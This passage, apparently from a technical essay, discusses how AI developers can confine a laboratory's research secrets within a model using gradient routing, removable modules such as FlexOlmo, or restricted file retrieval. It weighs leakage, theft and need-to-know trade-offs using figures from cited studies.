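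A model may also work out a secret it has never seen. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés asked the company's research agent, Co-Scientist, how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. His team had spent most of a decade finding the answer and had not published it. Within two days the agent proposed five explanations and ranked the team's own first. Google told him that the agent had not seen his work. This is the company's account of its own product, and even a good guess is less valuable than evidence that it is right.

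### Confining the record to one part of the network

Instead of leaving the record out, a developer can control which weights it changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general method for this. In its simplest form, each weight $\theta_j$ changes by

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j + \eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

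where $m_j(x)$ is 1 if document $x$ may change this weight and 0 if it may not. The developer sets aside some weights for the secret documents and sets $m_j(x)$ to 0 everywhere else when the model trains on one of them. After training, the developer can delete the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues used this form to get the last result in the table above. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% slower.

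Routing can work even when the developer misses some of the documents. Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of a model's internal activity. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" ended up there too, although nobody had routed them. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. Once the reserved part of the network is useful for a subject, the model relies on it for similar text, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

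Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text leaks into the weights that are kept. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserved some weights for Spanish, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as a normal model whose training data included 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By that measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights.

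That may be good enough for a dangerous subject, where somebody needs a lot of knowledge to do harm. It is less reassuring for research secrets, because Bertran and colleagues found that a note of 32 tokens can hold a successful training strategy, and 965,000 tokens would hold about 30,000 such notes. (The measure is an average over Spanish text, so it can't show whether any particular sentence got through.)

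A more recent method puts each subject in a separate module that the developer can switch on and off. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules beside the main part of each layer, which they call the core. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. A single training run therefore gives the developer a model with many possible settings.

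The researchers first tried this on children's stories, with separate modules for 4 of 48 topics. They scored each setting by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.95 means the ordinary model had predicted the same stories equally well after 95% of its training. With the right module on, the average score was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. With the module off, the score was much lower. For stories about a deadline, for example, it was 0.61 in one setting, compared with 0.65 with filtering. Those scores are fairly high, presumably because most of what helps with a story about a deadline also appears in other stories.

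Roland and colleagues then tried removing virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Lisp, a rare programming language, stood in for a niche or private codebase. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did. The method stayed close to filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between a model with the subject and one without it widened as the models grew.

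For a research secret, though, "about as well as filtering" may not be enough. In the experiments with real subjects, training on a module's documents also changed the core about half the time. This helps the model learn the subject, but some of what it learns may stay in the core when the module is off. A developer could keep these documents from ever changing the core, but the model would probably be less competent.

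*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove what a model learned from private data without leaving traces. The data's owner takes a finished public model, freezes its weights, and trains only an additional part, called an expert, to work alongside it. The private data never change the public model, so taking out the expert removes everything the model learned from them. When the researchers removed an expert for news articles, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

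All of these tests concern subjects or types of text, although writing code and answering mathematics questions are also skills. Cloud and colleagues also tested a habit. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to go to a diamond rather than a ghost on a grid of 25 squares, but could check which one it had reached only some of the time. The agent had a module for each, and when they could check, they let the attempt change only the module for the one it had reached. When they could check 5% of squares, the diamond module alone did about as well as other methods did with six times as many.

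Cloud and colleagues speculate that dispositions may be easier to confine than abilities. A security researcher and a criminal hacker, for instance, need much the same abilities but differ in what they are inclined to do with them. This is mildly encouraging for a developer whose secrets are dispositions. However, choosing the next experiment takes far more than choosing which square to head for. A laboratory's priors are also part of what makes a model good at research, whereas a hacker's intentions don't make him better at security.

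### What a removable module protects

Suppose the invented laboratory trains its core on public material and puts everything from its 1,000 logs into one module, as in FlexOlmo. The model has the competence $C(P+R)$ with the module on, but only $C(P)$ with it off. Taking out the module removes the best ratio, the prior about changes of order and the habit of checking for overlap with the test set, along with the competence that came from them, as expected from step 4 of the argument.

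The laboratory can still follow the need-to-know rule. Researchers who plan experiments on data mixing use the model with the module on and need about 10 runs per improvement. A contractor who writes software for the computing cluster uses it with the module off and loses nothing that the job requires. Although the competence can't be separated from the secrets, the module keeps both separate from the rest of the model, so nobody had to list the lessons.

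This doesn't refute the weak form of the argument, because the laboratory removed the secrets as a block, not item by item. It also doesn't refute the serious version of the strong form, because the contractor gets no benefit from the record. But neither form implies that a developer must choose between giving everyone the secrets and having no research model.

A developer could get the same protection by running two models, one trained with the record and one without it, so the main advantage of modules is lower cost. Roland and colleagues produced five settings in one training run, at about a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. The saving grows with the number of projects that need separate access.

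A module for the whole record would also hold useful habits that aren't secret, unless the core can learn them from public text. The contractor might therefore lose some of these habits needlessly. To prevent this, somebody would have to sort secret lessons from harmless ones, which brings back the difficulty behind the weak form.

People with access to the module can also get secrets out of it. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 mathematical documents from one expert's training data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and let it try ten times to continue the text. The model nearly reproduced 0.7% of the documents when the expert was one of several, and 1.6% when the expert ran alone. A public model that had never seen the documents nearly reproduced 0.1%. Even if the model never repeats a log, its advice still reveals something to anyone who sees it.

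A separate module is also convenient to steal. In the 800-million-weight model that Roland and colleagues trained, each module had about 49 million weights, or roughly 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The thief would need the core too, but copies of it would probably be on many more machines. On the other hand, the developer could guard the module more strictly than the core, which isn't possible when one set of weights contains everything.

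Secrets can also leak from the module back into the core through later training. A researcher might plan an experiment with the module on and save the plan in a shared folder that the developer later uses to train the core. To prevent this, the developer would have to track everything that people write with the module's help.

### Lessons that need several projects

The need-to-know rule often requires a separate module for each project, because people on one project may have no right to the secrets of another. Separate modules work well when their lessons are independent. For example, one module might lead the model to favour changes in the share of code, while another leads it to avoid a certain kind of filter. The model can do both at once.

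But suppose project A filters repeated pages lightly and tries 100 changes of order, of which 10 help. Project B filters strictly and tries another 100, none of which help. Someone who reads both records might suspect that order matters only when filtering is light. Neither record alone suggests this, because neither project varied its filtering. A module trained on A learns that changes of order succeed about once in ten tries, and a module trained on B learns that they don't work.

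Now suppose a third project, which filters strictly, asks the model for advice. With only A's module on, the model recommends changes of order, and the project wastes its runs. With both modules on, the model has two conflicting tendencies and has never learned that the right one depends on filtering. It might still give the right advice if the new project's notes resemble B's, but if they resemble A's in everything except filtering, its advice will probably be wrong.

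Shi and colleagues ran into a similar problem with FlexOlmo, in which a component called a router decides which experts handle each piece of text. Each dataset's owner trains an expert alongside only the public model, so training never compares one private expert with another. Shi and colleagues partly compensated for this by adjusting how readily the router picks a private expert and by briefly training the router on public text that resembled the private data.

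The next table compares FlexOlmo with models trained on all the data together, using average scores on several groups of tasks. The models combine public text with mathematics, educational text and code.

| Model | Hard reasoning tasks | Coding | Mathematics | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 35.6 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 36.9 |
| Separate experts (FlexOlmo) | 47.1 | 17.3 | 50.7 | 47.8 |
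| Joint training, same computing power, half the data | 48.6 | 22.2 | 49.4 | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the computing power, all the data | 54.4 | 27.0 | 53.4 | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo achieved about three-quarters of the best model's overall improvement over the public model, but only about 60% of its improvement in reasoning and coding. Part of that gap must come from the best model's extra computing power. With equal computing power, FlexOlmo did slightly better overall than a jointly trained model. The jointly trained model still did better in reasoning and coding, despite using only half the data, although its lead in reasoning is small enough to be due to chance. Some of what a model learns from one kind of text may therefore depend on training on another kind at the same time.

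The tasks in this comparison don't require combining two private facts, so they can't show how badly separate modules would do on the question about order. Roland and colleagues' finding that switching on several modules at once does no harm can't show this either, because they tested whether the modules interfere with each other, but not whether the model can draw a conclusion that needs two of them.

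A developer could train another module on the records of A and B together and restrict it to people cleared for both. But with ten projects, there are 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so the developer would have to guess in advance which ones are worth training. If no one may read the records of both projects, no one can notice that filtering explains the difference, so the need-to-know rule prevents the laboratory from learning the lesson whether or not it uses AI.

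### Keeping know-how in files

A model can compare two projects without special training if it can read both records when it needs them. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They saw this as a weakness for models that anyone can download. But they note that a company running its own model could use this ability to control access, by letting the model search a restricted database only when it works for trusted users.

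The same arrangement would suit research secrets. The model would be trained on public material and would be given a project's files only when someone with access to them asks a question. A researcher cleared for projects A and B could have the model compare the two projects' logs, and nobody would have to train a module for the pair. When the researcher's clearance ends, the developer can block that person's access to the files without changing the model.

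The files could hold procedures as well as facts. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, built a store of 32 million short procedures from public examples of models solving problems. A language model split each example into smaller questions and wrote how to approach each one, without the details of the example's calculation. When another model was given a new problem, it first wrote a description of the difficulty. A search program then found procedures for similar questions and inserted them into the model's reasoning.

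Averaged over three models and six sets of problems in mathematics, science and coding, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.0%. Part of this gain came from making several attempts and favouring the shorter ones, which the method also does. With that selection but without the procedures, average accuracy was 53.3%, based on the researchers' figures, so the procedures themselves added about 5 percentage points.

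The form of the text also mattered. When Wu and colleagues gave the models the opening sections of the original examples instead of procedures, each model scored lower on average than it had without help. A laboratory that only lets its model search old logs might therefore be disappointed, at least if the logs are long and the useful part is hard to find.

Wu and colleagues also tried stores limited to one field. For mathematics and coding, a store that mixed all fields worked better than any subset from the same field. Procedures from coding even helped with mathematics more than procedures from mathematics did, perhaps because both involve breaking problems down and checking the work. Dividing a store by project could likewise cut people off from useful lessons from projects that look unrelated to theirs.

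Some scientists already write down parts of their know-how for AI agents. Google DeepMind describes *skills*, which are instructions for doing a task, often in plain text files. The company believes that models have the knowledge in papers and textbooks but lack the craft that scientists develop through years of practice and failure, and that skills make "some of this know-how portable". One of its computational biologists says she has turned aspects of her research process into skills. The company gives no measurements of how much this helps.

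Access to a skill file is easy to restrict, but the file is also easy to copy. Skill files also contain only what a scientist or a model managed to put into words. An agent could write many more of them than people have time for, but it would still have to notice each lesson first. The condition on changes of order would be in the files only if a person or program had compared projects A and B.

Raw logs avoid this difficulty, because the model can search them for the lesson when a question comes up. The experiment by Lin and colleagues gives some idea of how well this works for research judgement. Reading the record in the prompt produced slightly less than half the improvement that reinforcement learning did for ordinary language models, and almost three-quarters for diffusion models. The reinforcement learning also had help from another model and from new experiments. But a real laboratory's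 record would be far too long to fit into a prompt, so the model would have to search it and might miss the relevant logs.
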